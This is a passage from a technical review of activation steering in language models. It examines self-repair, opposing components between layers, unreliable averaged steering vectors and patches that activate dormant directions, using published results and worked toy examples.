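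*Stories in Space* (2026) reports a similar failure in ordinary steering. Probes at the edited layer detected a single-layer edit, but the edit disappeared after a few layers and left the model's behaviour unchanged. Steering a range of layers did affect the output. This is consistent with the model repeatedly recomputing the signal and the experimenter repeatedly overwriting it, but the effect could also come from the greater total strength of steering many layers.

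*Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (2026) reports a larger recovery. The edit rotated a small part of the stream closely tied to the next prediction by about 102 degrees at an early layer. By the second-to-last layer, that part was within 2 degrees of its unedited direction in all seven standard dense models. Models that send each token through only some of their components recovered less fully, and one of them was still off by about 30 degrees on a more varied set of prompts. However, the angle can shrink without any repair if the stream grows with depth in both the edited and unedited runs.

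### Why a network might correct small changes

Developers don't normally train language models to withstand edits to their activations, but one proposal is that models develop this ability because they need it to handle noise in their own activations. A model seems to represent more features than its activations have dimensions, so the features overlap and interfere with one another, and later layers would have to remove the interference without removing the features.

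Small changes to activations seem to disappear. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) describes regions within which moving an activation barely alters the output, though the output changes sharply at the boundary. Training produces these regions, since models with random weights do not have them. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested whether later layers remove noise but preserve real features. If they do, a push towards a mixture of two features should have to be larger than a push towards one before later activations change much. In six models, they pushed early activations towards directions for concepts such as gender or wealth, and towards mixtures of two such directions. They summarised the results with an exponent that equals 2 if mixtures and single concepts need the same push.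 The exponent was about 2.3 for concepts and about 2 for random directions. This difference is consistent but small. For two equally sensitive directions, their formula implies that an even mixture needs a push only about 5 per cent larger.

*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) describes the stable regions as basins into which the layers funnel activations. When the researchers inserted artificial activations, these behaved increasingly like natural ones as they passed through successive layers. The researchers call this a passive process, which follows from the shape of the computation and requires no response to damage.

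On this account, a steering vector works if it pushes an activation across the boundary into another basin, for instance from complying with a request to refusing it. If it falls short, the later layers return the activation to where it started. The distance to the boundary varies between inputs, so a fixed strength can work on one and have no visible effect on another. Finlayson and colleagues adjusted the strength for each input so that the activation landed in the target basin. When steering from English to Chinese, this produced 19 per cent fewer non-Chinese tokens and 4 per cent more Chinese tokens than a fixed strength did.

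### Edits that persist

Many edits survive the later layers. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, added a steering vector at layer 16 of Llama 3.1 8B, for one token only, to push the model towards asking a particular kind of question. At layers 20, 24, 28 and 31, Morise measured how far the pattern of active sparse autoencoder latents was from the pattern that such questions normally produce. At every layer measured, the distance varied smoothly with the steering strength, and roughly the same strength brought the pattern closest to the target, so the edit was still present fifteen layers after it was made. The later layers may have weakened it, but the distances can't show this because each layer had its own autoencoder and the distances are not comparable between layers. Little of the change carried over to the next token, so the edit has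 to be repeated as the model writes.

Shih and colleagues tested persistence more directly by adding a steering vector at one layer and subtracting the same vector at a later one. If the model had already turned the edit into another lasting change, the subtraction would not remove the effect. In all 14 cases, the subtraction eliminated the effect unless it came late in the network, around blocks 22 to 24 in a Qwen model and 18 to 25 in a Llama model. The effect therefore depended on the vector remaining in the stream for much of the model's depth. However, they tested only vectors already known to work, so the result doesn't rule out repair as the reason others fail.

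Measurements differ on how much of the edit's direction survives in later layers. In *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025), a study of steering for mathematical reasoning, the change gradually lost some of its alignment with the injected direction, then regained part of it in later layers. In *Detecting the Disturbance* (2025), the part of the change along the injected direction shrank exponentially with depth. The paper interprets this as active recovery and uses it to help explain why late injections failed to influence the output. But a loss that builds up layer by layer should weaken early injections most, as it did in LLaDA.

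An edit can persist even as its component along the original direction shrinks. Hu and colleagues found that the total change usually grew with depth. This can happen while the component shrinks if later layers convert the edit into changes in other directions, which may still affect the output.

The number of layers left after an edit does not reliably predict whether the model will repair the change either. *Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) examined models that make predictions from tables of data. Removing a layer often lowered performance, which then recovered over the following layers. But in one of the models, TabPFN-2.5, performance typically did not recover from changes to the early layers, even though these changes left the most layers in which repair could happen.

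The test that Gupta and colleagues used on ablations would also work for steering. An experimenter could take a vector that fails on a given input, hold the later components at their outputs from the unedited run, and see whether the vector then has its intended effect. If it does, those components' response was blocking it. None of these studies included this test on a failed steering vector, so the case for repair is stronger for ablations than for steering.

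## The view that the opposition was there before the edit

Part of the repair in the previous section came from components that had been lowering the right answer's logit and lowered it less after the ablation. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that this is the general pattern. On their account, some later components oppose an earlier component's signal in every ordinary run, in proportion to its strength, so ablating the earlier component removes that opposition rather than switching on something new.

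### A head that suppresses repeated words

The best-understood example is an attention head in GPT-2 Small. In *Copy Suppression*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) worked out what this head does across ordinary web text. Given the phrase "All's fair in love and", components in earlier layers predict "love" again, because a word that has appeared once is more likely to appear again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers that word's logit, which leaves more probability for "war". To measure how much of the head's behaviour this explains, the researchers removed everything it does except attending to words the model is already predicting and lowering their logits. What remained accounted for 76.9 per cent of the head's effect on the model's predictions.

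In every ordinary run of the name task from the previous section, the name movers raise the right name's logit and this head lowers it somewhat. If an experimenter ablates the name movers, the head has less of a prediction to suppress, so it lowers the logit less. This head and a second one like it accounted for 39 per cent of the self-repair in that task. Much of the rest came from the backup name movers, which attend less to a name while the name movers are copying it. When the copying stops, they attend to the name more and raise its logit.

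### How a fixed rule can pass for repair

In the previous section's toy model, a component was either present or absent. This invented example adds the strengths in between. The strength of a core component's signal, λ, is +1 in a normal run, 0 when an experimenter has removed the signal, and −1 when the experimenter has inverted it so that it favours the wrong answer. The core contributes 4λ to the score for the right answer, and a later component, the counterweight, contributes 1 − 2λ. The last column shows the total if the later component were instead a switch that contributes −1 when λ is at least 0.25 and +1 when λ is lower.

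| λ | Core | Counterweight | Total | Total with a switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 4 | −1 | 3 | 3 |
| +0.5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| −1 | −4 | 3 | −1 | −3 |

Removing the core's signal lowers the total from 3 to 1. An experimenter who knows that the core contributes 4 expects a loss of 4 but sees a loss of 2. Under the formula that Rushing and Nanda use, the other 2 is self-repair. The counterweight's contribution has changed from −1 to +1, although it still follows the same rule.

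Holding the counterweight at its old output, as Gupta and colleagues held their backup heads, would not reveal this. The total would fall by the full 4, to −1, and the switch would give the same result. A deletion compares only the rows for +1 and 0, where the two totals agree, so distinguishing the counterweight from the switch requires a dose between 0 and +1.

### The dose axis

Ahmad and colleagues therefore change the signal in steps, and they call λ the dose. They use pairs of prompts that differ in one respect, such as a true statement and a false version of it. If the core component has activation a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, a dose of λ sets it to

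a(λ) = m − (λ/2)(a′ − a)

where m is the midpoint of a and a′. A dose of +1 leaves the activation as it was, and −1 gives it the partner's value. At 0 it sits at the midpoint, which is the same for both prompts and so carries no information about which one the model is reading.

To measure what a later component r contributes at a given dose, they replace its activation with the one it has on the partner prompt at the same dose, and record how far the score for the correct answer falls. Their proposed law is that this contribution follows a straight line:

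E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

Here own_r is the component's contribution when the core's signal is absent, and the slope γ_r is the change in that contribution per unit of dose. A component with a negative slope is a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is a relay, which passes the core's signal on. In the worked example, own_r is 1 and γ_r is −2.

The standard ablations are also doses on this axis, but the experimenter doesn't choose them. Setting the core to a value v amounts to a dose of

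λ(v) = 2(m − v)/(a′ − a)

Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Zero ablation gives a dose of −2 on the true statement, well past inversion. On the false statement it gives a dose of +2, which doubles the signal the experimenter meant to remove. Mean ablation is gentler on average, but its dose varies widely between prompts. If the mean is 4.5, the dose on the true statement is 0.25. In another pair, with activations of 4.2 and 3.8, the same mean gives a dose of 2.5 on the true statement, because calculating the dose involves dividing by the difference between the two activations, which is much smaller in this pair.

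In the real data, some mean ablations reached a dose of 5.1 in absolute value. When resample ablation drew from an even mix of true and false statements, the dose was roughly equally likely to be +1, which changes nothing, or −1.

If ablations vary this much in strength, that variation may explain some of the noise that Rushing and Nanda found in self-repair. This remains a conjecture, because Rushing and Nanda ablated heads on ordinary text, where a token has no opposite partner to define an ablation's strength, and Ahmad and colleagues did not reanalyse those measurements.

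### Tests on true and false statements

Ahmad and colleagues tested the law in instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In every prompt, they gave the model a statement and asked whether it was true or false. The core was one or two neurons in each model, and inverting them reduced the score for the correct verdict by 53 to 57 per cent.

The researchers chose the later components from the weights alone, before running any ablation. They looked for neurons, and similar small parts of attention heads, whose output raises or lowers the logits of words such as "true", "false" or "fake". Of the 81 that the core could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero. Of those 68, 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

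In Gemma, one neuron that raises the score of the word "wrong" lowered the correct verdict's score, summed over a pair of statements, by 2.1 in the ordinary run and raised it by 1.1 when the core was fully inverted. In Qwen, the strongest counterweight's contribution went from −5.7 to −1.0 between the same two conditions. It still lowered the score at full inversion and raised it only at higher doses.

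The researchers fitted each line at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested its predictions at +0.5 and −0.5. The held-out R², the share of variation that the lines predicted, was between 0.65 and 0.91 depending on the model. This is good evidence that the average response has no sharp jump, but weaker evidence that it follows a straight line, because the new doses lay between the fitted ones and a slightly curved line predicted the results better.

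A smooth average also doesn't guarantee a smooth response on each prompt. The results are averages over roughly 500 to 600 pairs of statements per model. If a component switched on abruptly at a different dose for each prompt, the average could still be close to a straight line.

The response levels off at doses below −1, so the researchers claim the law only for doses between −1 and +1. They did not test doses above +1, the range that would include steering that strengthens an existing signal.

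If the opposition is a standing part of the network, it should leave some trace in the weights, and it does. The more closely a component's input weights align with what the core writes, the larger its slope tends to be, with a rank correlation between 0.55 and 0.82 in the four models. However, the alignment predicts only the size of the slope, not its sign, so it can't be used to distinguish a counterweight from a relay. It also correlates with a component's ordinary contribution about as strongly as with its slope.

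The task is narrow, with one kind of question and a one-word answer. The search also selected components by their vocabulary, so the ratio of 52 to 16 is weak evidence about networks in general, and the search would have missed any opposing component whose output doesn't correspond to readable words.

### The same law in GPT-2's name task

The name task is a fairer test in one respect, because other researchers had already chosen the heads. Ahmad and colleagues used two of the three name movers as the core and examined the ten heads in the published circuit that come after them. Seven of the ten followed the law. All seven were counterweights, and five were backup name movers. The copy-suppression head had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13.

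The other suppressing head, which takes much of its input from the copy-suppression head, had a curved response that fell and then rose as the dose changed. When the researchers also controlled the dose of the copy-suppression head, the curve became a straight line.

At a dose of 0, halfway between its two ordinary outputs, a name mover presumably still writes both names, each at about half strength, and only the difference between them disappears. The ablation that first revealed the backup heads instead removed both names from the name movers' output. A backup head that responds to the absence of both names would respond little to changes in dose, so the backup heads' shallow slopes may understate what they do after a real deletion.

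### Opposition between neighbouring layers

If the opposition exists before an edit, it should also be visible in an unedited model. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, compared what each layer adds to the residual stream with what the next layer adds. In five of seven model families, the two contributions tended to point in partly opposite directions, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2 (−1 means exactly opposite). Layers further apart did not show this opposition. In OLMo 7B, which has public training checkpoints, the pattern emerged about a fifth of the way through training.

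Patrawala and colleagues then scaled one layer's output to between zero and twice its usual size before the next layer read it. The opposition strengthened almost linearly as the scale increased. When they removed the output, the next layer often wrote in the missing direction instead of against it, especially early in the network. A counterweight with a positive own_r would do this, as in the worked example, but they say a separate repair mechanism may be responsible instead.

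GPT-2 did not show the pattern between whole layers, even though it contains the copy-suppression head. Opposition between layers and opposition between individual heads may therefore have different causes.

A counterweight with the same slope everywhere would weaken steering by a predictable amount. If the worked example still held at λ = 2, raising the dose from 1 to 2 would add 4 through the core and subtract 2 through the counterweight, so the edit would have half its expected effect in every context. The opposition can explain why an edit works in one context and fails in another only if it depends on the input.

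The opposition seems to depend on context. In Llama 3.1 8B, an average of 12.4 pairs of neighbouring layers opposed each other on a line break, but only 7.6 on the word "sustainability", and the number rose by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Copy suppression depends on context more directly, because the head can suppress a word only if it has already appeared. A steering vector that pushes a model towards "love" should therefore meet more resistance in a text that already contains the word, though neither study tested this.

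Patrawala and colleagues found that, of the directions in which a layer wrote most strongly, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and reinforced others. They suggest steering along directions that the next layer doesn't cancel. They also note that the opposition starts to weaken once a layer's output exceeds twice its usual size, which might explain why effective steering has sometimes needed up to ten times a feature's highest natural value. They didn't test either idea with steering experiments.

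### A threshold or a proportional response

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, studied the same heads in GPT-2 Small and favour the repair view, writing that an ablation "can activate a dormant backup", but their measurements fit both views. The eight backup heads together added 0.57 logits to the right name's lead before the three name movers were removed, so the backups were not dormant, and 1.68 afterwards. If the removal counts as a dose of 0, a line with own_r of 1.68 and a slope of −1.11 gives both numbers, but a line can be drawn through any two points. The backup heads also contributed more with each additional name mover the researchers removed. Either a proportional response or a set of thresholds that different prompts cross at different stages would produce this increase.

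Gong and colleagues also prove that measuring one component at a time in the intact model can fail to distinguish a perfectly dormant backup from an irrelevant component. Ahmad and colleagues say that their results do not rule out such backups. Their law does not cover a component that has no slope in ordinary runs and becomes active only after an ablation.

Measuring how a component responds to changes of different sizes and directions can therefore help distinguish the two explanations. A component that switches on to repair damage should respond only once a disturbance passes a threshold, whereas a counterweight should respond to every change, however small, in proportion to its size. A counterweight's contribution also rises when the signal weakens and falls when it strengthens, while a component that detects damage might respond in the same way to both.

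Long generations are a good place to look for a threshold. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) found that when a steering vector pushes Llama-3.3-70B off topic, the model occasionally stops, writes something like "wait, that's not right", and returns to the task while the vector is still active. Ablating 26 SAE latents made these repeated attempts at the task 25 per cent less frequent.

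To test whether the opposition switches on or was already there, an experimenter could increase the steering strength in small steps on the same prompt, in both directions, and record the 26 latents at every token. If the latents stay at their resting level up to some strength and then jump, something has switched on. If they already shift at strengths too weak to cause a restart, and shift the opposite way when the steering is reversed, they seem to be acting like a counterweight. The experimenter would have to examine each generation separately, because averaging would blur the thresholds. Counting restarts at different strengths would not settle the question, because a restart either happens or doesn't, and a signal that rises gradually could still trigger one.

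The model may be reacting to the off-topic sentences it has already written rather than to the edit. Running the steered and unsteered models over the same fixed text would separate these effects. The experimenter could then fit a line to the latents' response at weak doses and, in a strongly steered generation, set them to the values the line predicts. If the model recovers as often as before, a proportional response is enough to explain the recovery. If it recovers less often, the latents' response at high doses includes something the line doesn't capture.

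## The view that one direction does not fit every input

A steering vector can fail without any resistance from later layers, because it points the wrong way for the input. Repair and standing opposition both explain why an edit has less effect than expected. They don't as easily explain an edit that has the opposite of its intended effect, since a later layer would have to overcorrect, or oppose the signal with more than the signal's full strength. If the vector is an average over inputs that each need a different direction, we should expect some reversals.

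### Building a vector from paired examples

Most of the evidence comes from contrastive activation addition, the averaging recipe from the first section. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, illustrates it with a question about patience. The prompt offers the model (A) 100 dollars after a week or (B) 10 dollars right now. To build a vector for impatience, the experimenter runs the prompt twice, once with "B" already filled in as the answer and once with "A", and records the residual stream at the answer each time. Subtracting the second recording from the first gives one difference:

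dᵢ = h(question i with the matching answer) − h(question i with the other answer)

The steering vector v is the mean of these differences over all the questions. The experimenter multiplies v by the strength α and adds the result at the same layer while the model writes.

Both runs contain the same question, so most of what the model represents about dollars and weeks should cancel in the subtraction. The difference between having written "B" and having written "A" remains, but it should largely cancel in the average if each letter is the impatient answer equally often. Averaging also removes anything else that varies between questions, so if the model represents impatience about money differently from impatience about food, v keeps only what the two have in common.

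*A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) compared three simple ways to compute a steering vector: averaging, taking the main axis of variation in the activations, and taking a vector from a trained classifier. Averaging worked better than the other two on most tasks.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, tested this method on Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen 14B Chat. The effect varied widely across inputs, and a significant share of inputs were anti-steerable, meaning the vector moved the model away from the intended behaviour.

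An average can hide inputs that a vector steers the wrong way. Suppose a vector moves a behaviour score by +2 on six inputs and by −1 on four. The mean is (6 × 2 − 4 × 1) / 10 = +0.8, so the vector appears to work even though it lowers the score on 40 per cent of inputs. If the effects grow in proportion to the strength α, doubling α raises the mean to +1.6 but lowers the score on the four anti-steerable inputs by 2 instead of 1.

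Some apparent successes also had little to do with the behaviour. Tan and colleagues traced part of the variation to the models' preference for particular answers, such as "Yes" over "No", which persisted even with balanced training data. A vector that only makes "Yes" more likely will seem to promote a behaviour when "Yes" is the answer that matches it, and to suppress it otherwise.

Behaviours that were hard to steer in one model tended to be hard to steer in the other. This makes it less likely that the cause is a few downstream components peculiar to each network, though similar training could produce similar components. Vectors also carried over best to new prompts when the model already showed the behaviour without steering. Tan and colleagues saw this as a potential problem because people will want to steer models towards behaviours they don't normally produce.

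Braun's study, which became more widely available in February 2026, looked for the reason why some behaviours are so much harder to steer. It used 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's personality, its opinions and potentially dangerous tendencies. For each set, Braun built a vector from 250 questions at layer 13 of Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, and tested it on 500 others. The score for each test question was

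m = logit of the matching answer − logit of the other answer

and a question counted as anti-steerable if steering at a strength of 1 lowered m. About a third of all test questions did. The share ranged from 3 per cent for the best behaviour to 50 per cent for the worst, where the vector was as likely to push a question the wrong way as the right way. This is a strict count, since it includes drops too small to change the model's answer.

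Braun then tried seven ways of writing the training prompts, some with an added instruction or five worked examples. The resulting vectors for the same behaviour often pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86. None of the seven was clearly best, and with each one, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on between 29 and 43 per cent of questions.

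Behaviours that were hard to steer with one kind of prompt were usually hard to steer with the others, but individual questions were much less consistent. A question that moved the right way under one vector often moved the wrong way under another, and the effects of the vectors built from five worked examples were negatively correlated with those of many other vectors. This supports the view that the vector is at fault, because a downstream cause would tend to make a question hard to steer with every vector for that behaviour. The evidence would be stronger if it covered only questions with sizeable effects, because an effect close to zero can change sign for trivial reasons.

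### When the examples disagree about the direction

Braun's main explanation is directional agreement, which measures how closely the individual differences line up with the vector made from them:

directional agreement = mean of cos(dᵢ, v)

Agreement is 1 if every difference points exactly the same way as v, and close to 0 if v is almost perpendicular to a typical difference. Across the 36 behaviours, higher agreement correlated with larger average effects and fewer anti-steerable questions.

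Averaging differences does more harm when they vary in direction than when they vary only in size. If two questions have differences of (2, 0) and (4, 0), the mean is (3, 0), which is too long for the first and too short for the second but moves both in the right direction. If the differences are instead (3, 1) and (−3, 1), they are equally long, but their horizontal parts cancel and the mean is (0, 1). Adding this vector at any strength moves neither question along the horizontal axis, which accounts for most of each difference.

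In the real data, the lengths of the differences, relative to their average, varied about as much for steerable behaviours as for unsteerable ones, so variation in length can't explain why some behaviours were so much harder to steer. However, averaging the differences into a steering vector shortened them more for the less steerable behaviours. A typical difference was about twice as long as the steering vector for the most steerable behaviours, and more than four times as long for the least steerable.

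If all the differences have the same length, this ratio equals 1 divided by the directional agreement. The two figures then correspond to agreements of about 0.5 and less than 0.25, so even the best vectors were at roughly 60 degrees to a typical difference. That is fairly close for a space with 4,096 dimensions, where two unrelated vectors are nearly always almost perpendicular. Some gap is also expected, because much of each difference is presumably detail about one question that averaging should remove.

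Cancellation also shortens the steering vector, so the same strength setting produces a weaker edit. This may explain some of the link between agreement and average effect. It explains the reversals less well, because under the slope formula from the first section, shortening a small edit doesn't change the sign of its effect.

Other results also suggest that direction matters. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) found that, in a synthetic setting where the true direction was known, measures of this kind strongly tracked how close the recovered vector came to it. *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts* (Bas and Novak, 2025) found almost no correlation (−0.05) across 50 behaviours between steering success and the size of the gap between positive and negative examples.

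But agreement between examples doesn't guarantee a good vector. Adding instructions to Braun's training prompts made the differences agree so much more closely that ten pairs were often enough to determine the vector's direction, yet steering became no more reliable. One likely reason is that an instruction adds much the same difference to every pair, which increases agreement but provides no information about how the model represents the behaviour.

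The correlation is also between whole behaviours, whereas the claim is about individual inputs. Braun did not check whether the questions that moved the wrong way were the ones whose own differences pointed away from v. A direct test would add to each question that moved the wrong way its own difference instead of the average. If the question then moved the right way, averaging was the problem; otherwise, the cause would be something else, possibly downstream.

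Averaging might also miss a better single vector. For the behaviours that were hard to steer, the activations for matching and non-matching answers overlapped along v, while trained classifiers found other directions that separated them almost perfectly. But Braun fitted and tested these classifiers on the same 1,000 activations, and 1,000 points in 4,096 dimensions can nearly always be separated, even with random labels. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues, 2025), a shorter account of these experiments, concludes that steering is unreliable where the model has no coherent direction for the behaviour. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from only one model and only multiple-choice questions.

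### Personality traits and public figures

Bas and Novak studied longer answers and a wider range of behaviours. They built a vector for each behaviour at layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. To do this, they used five prompts that encouraged the behaviour and five that discouraged it, and paired each prompt with 20 questions. For comparison, they just told the same model which character to play. GPT-4.1 then scored each answer from 0 to 100 for how strongly it showed the behaviour.

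| Kind of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift dispositions the model already has but struggles to inject knowledge. The model did know about Marie Curie, though, since a prompt alone drew that knowledge out. A more specific explanation is that an answer in her voice needs different facts for each question, so averaging over 20 questions would keep her general manner and lose most of the facts. Extraversion would lose less, because an extravert can sound much the same on any subject.

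The ranking in the table is not fully secure, because it changed when Bas and Novak varied the steering strength. Stock characters and formatting habits then reached the highest peak scores and personality traits peaked lower, the opposite of their order in the table. Only the public figures did badly in both tests.

Steering also produced less relevant and less coherent answers than prompting. Steered answers averaged 44.0 for relevance to the question and 49.3 for coherence, while prompted answers scored around 80 and 88. The trait score measures neither, so a steered model could score well for extraversion while failing to answer the question. As the steering strength increased, the trait usually became more pronounced and then faded.

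A behaviour with a single name may involve more than one direction. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) applied the same edits at the same strength to four models while they either filled in a questionnaire about risk or performed a risk-taking task. The directions that changed what the models reported about themselves were largely separate from those that changed what they did. A "risk" vector built from questionnaire answers may therefore have little effect on a model's decisions.

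### One vector that steers four tasks

So far, the difficulty has been finding the right direction for a given input. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) questions whether a direction has a fixed meaning at all. The hypothesis is that networks represent high-level concepts as directions in activation space. Hewitt tests two principles from a version by Chris Olah of Anthropic: that concepts combine by adding their vectors, and that a longer vector in the same direction means more of the same concept.

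Steering vectors do not always keep the same kind of effect when their strength changes, or combine their effects when added together. Hewitt trained a single vector that steered a language model toward four different tasks, one of which was writing with negative sentiment. Only the vector's strength determined the task, and each of the four strengths produced one task without the other three. In a second experiment, two vectors each steered the model toward a different task, but adding both at once steered it toward a third task unrelated to either.

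Very simple components can behave like this. Consider an invented network with two signals, a and b, and three outputs:

task 1 = max(0, a − b)

task 2 = max(0, b − a)

task 3 = max(0, a + b − 1)

Setting only a to 1 switches on task 1, and setting only b to 1 switches on task 2. When both are 1, the first two outputs are 0 and only task 3 is on. A few more such units can make an output respond to a limited band of strengths. For example,

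max(0, a − 1) − 2 max(0, a − 2) + max(0, a − 3)

is 1 when a is 2, and 0 when a is at most 1 or at least 3.

*How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* explains why the residual stream being a sum does not imply that steering will behave predictably, contrary to what supporters of steering sometimes argue. The added vector stays in the sum, but it changes the input to every later layer, and the resulting changes in those layers' outputs have no simple relation to the vector. Evidence that steering works therefore has to come from experiments rather than from the architecture.

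One objection to Hewitt's results is that gradient descent adjusted the vectors until they had these effects, so they may reveal little about vectors made by averaging a model's own activations. Hewitt replies that averages of activations are odd objects too, and that nobody has given a defensible definition of a natural vector that would exclude the counterexamples. Hewitt adds that trained vectors steer better than averaged ones. That claim is compatible with the good results for averaging in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods*, which compared averaging with other simple methods.

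The reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that averaged vectors change their meaning in this way, and the evidence on whether they do is mixed. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues described in the previous section, later components responded almost linearly as the dose varied between −1 and +1. In Bas and Novak's study, some traits faded at high strengths, which violates the rule that a longer vector produces more of the same effect. But this is a much milder violation than a switch to another task, and the model's general loss of coherence may be the cause.

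In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla tested more directly what steering vectors represent by decomposing them into SAE latents. If a vector encoded a concept, the latent for that concept should be among its main components. Across 950 concepts, four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the matching latent was in the top 20 in at most 0.4 per cent of cases, no better than chance. The autoencoder could partly explain this result, since it was trained to decompose ordinary activations and a steering vector is a difference between activations.

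Hewitt accepts that some directions may behave linearly in some contexts, and objects only to relying on that linearity. A vector that passes a test at one strength therefore needs to be tested again at a higher one, and two vectors that each work alone need to be tested together.

### Edits that adapt to the input

Many of these failures might disappear with a more flexible edit. Braun, Krasheninnikov and colleagues called for researchers to look beyond linear methods in *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* in 2024. If r is the activation before the edit, three levels of flexibility are

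constant edit: r + αv

strength depends on the input: r + (u·r + c) v

direction depends on the input: r + Wr + b

where u and b are vectors, c is a number and W is a matrix, all fixed in advance. In the second form, u·r + c can be negative, which reverses the push. It could therefore correct an anti-steerable input, as long as the activation contains some sign of which way that input needs to go. The third form can also handle inputs that need pushes in unrelated directions.

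An edit with more adjustable parameters is more flexible, but it can also overfit its training examples. *Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* (2024) found this trade-off in a toy classification task. An edit of the third kind did better than a constant vector when the required change was complex, but it needed more data when the change was easy.

An example of the second kind comes from a small Qwen model that tended to repeat itself in mathematics problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra improved the model's results by rewriting some of its weights. *A closer look at "Sparks of Weight-Space Programming"* (ZhiW, 2026) shows that the new weights are equivalent to pushing the activations along a fixed direction, with a strength that depends on the current activations. Training the part that sets the strength, while keeping the direction fixed, improved the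 results further. Like the modest gains that Finlayson and colleagues made when steering from English to Chinese, this suggests that choosing the strength well for each input is worth the effort.

Feng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Activation Steering*, adapt the strength and also edit far fewer activations. They argue that steering a whole attention head mixes helpful changes with harmful ones. Their method, AUSteer, looks for single activations that are consistently higher, or consistently lower, in good answers than in matching bad ones. It selects at most 100 and rescales each:

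new xᵢ = (1 + γᵢ) xᵢ

The factor γᵢ is positive if the activation is usually higher in good answers and negative if it is usually lower, and its magnitude is larger when the pattern is more consistent. The size of the change also depends on the activation value the input has already produced.

In a preliminary experiment on yes-or-no questions, Llama 2 7B Chat answered 70.52 per cent correctly without steering. An existing method that steers all 128 activations of one attention head raised this to 73.70 per cent, and steering only one of the 128 raised it to 74.53 per cent. Steering four helpful activations did even better, but adding two harmful ones to the four lowered the score. The researchers chose the single activation after testing every fourth one in the head, so luck may explain some of its narrow lead. The researchers' full method also beat several existing methods on a range of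 tasks, including mathematics and open-ended writing.

These results support narrower edits, but they don't show that adapting the strength prevents reversals, because accuracy is a net figure. A gain of four points could mean that steering corrected four answers in every hundred and spoiled none, or that it corrected 20 and spoiled 16. To settle this, Feng and colleagues would have to report how many individual questions moved the wrong way under a constant edit and under their adaptive one.

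The rescaling rule can even move an activation in the wrong direction. Suppose an activation is usually −1 in good answers and −2 in bad ones. It is higher in good answers, so γᵢ is positive. If its current value is −1.5 and γᵢ is 0.2, the new value is −1.8, which is closer to the bad answers. Feng and colleagues count it as an advantage that the rule preserves an activation's sign, but here it makes a negative value more negative when it should make it less negative. The method's good average results suggest that such cases don't dominate, but averages can also hide them.

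Adapting an edit's strength to the input doesn't answer Hewitt's challenge either, because the edit will then use many different strengths, and Hewitt's vector performed different tasks at different strengths. A curved path might do better. The experimenter would take several short steps instead of one long one, choosing a new direction after each. This requires a reliable measure, at every step, of whether the model is getting closer to the intended behaviour, and one that also works on inputs the experimenter has never tried.

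## The view that the edit puts the model in a state it never enters

An edit can create a combination of activations that no ordinary input produces, and the later layers can happen to turn that combination into the intended output. Such an edit may stop working, or do something else, in a context that nobody tested.

### Waking a dormant direction

The clearest case comes from Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied activation patching along a single direction instead of a whole component. If a and b are a layer's activations on two inputs and v is a direction of length 1, the patch gives b the same amount of v that a has, and leaves the rest of b alone:

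patched b = b + ((a − b) · v) v

This can change the output only if the two inputs differ along v and later layers respond to v. A direction the model uses meets both conditions. But v can also meet them by mixing a disconnected direction, which varies with the input but has no effect on the output, with an unrelated dormant direction, which would affect the output if it changed but stays constant on ordinary inputs.

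Suppose a layer has two activations, p and q. Later layers don't use p, which is +1 on input A and −1 on input B. They add 2q to the model's score, but q is 0 on both inputs. The signal that determines the model's answer bypasses this layer and adds +1 to the score on A and −1 on B. A positive score gives A's answer. The table shows what happens when an experimenter patches from A into B.

| What the patch copies | p | q | Score |
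|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| p | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| q | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Both p and q | +1 | 0 | −1 |
| The diagonal, v = (1, 1)/√2 | 0 | 1 | +1 |

The inputs differ by (2, 0), which has a component of √2 along the diagonal, so the last patch adds √2 v = (1, 1). This sets q to 1 and gives B exactly the same score as A, although the real signal is still −1. Copying the whole layer has no effect. The patched activation has the same length as the natural ones, so it would pass a check for oversized edits.

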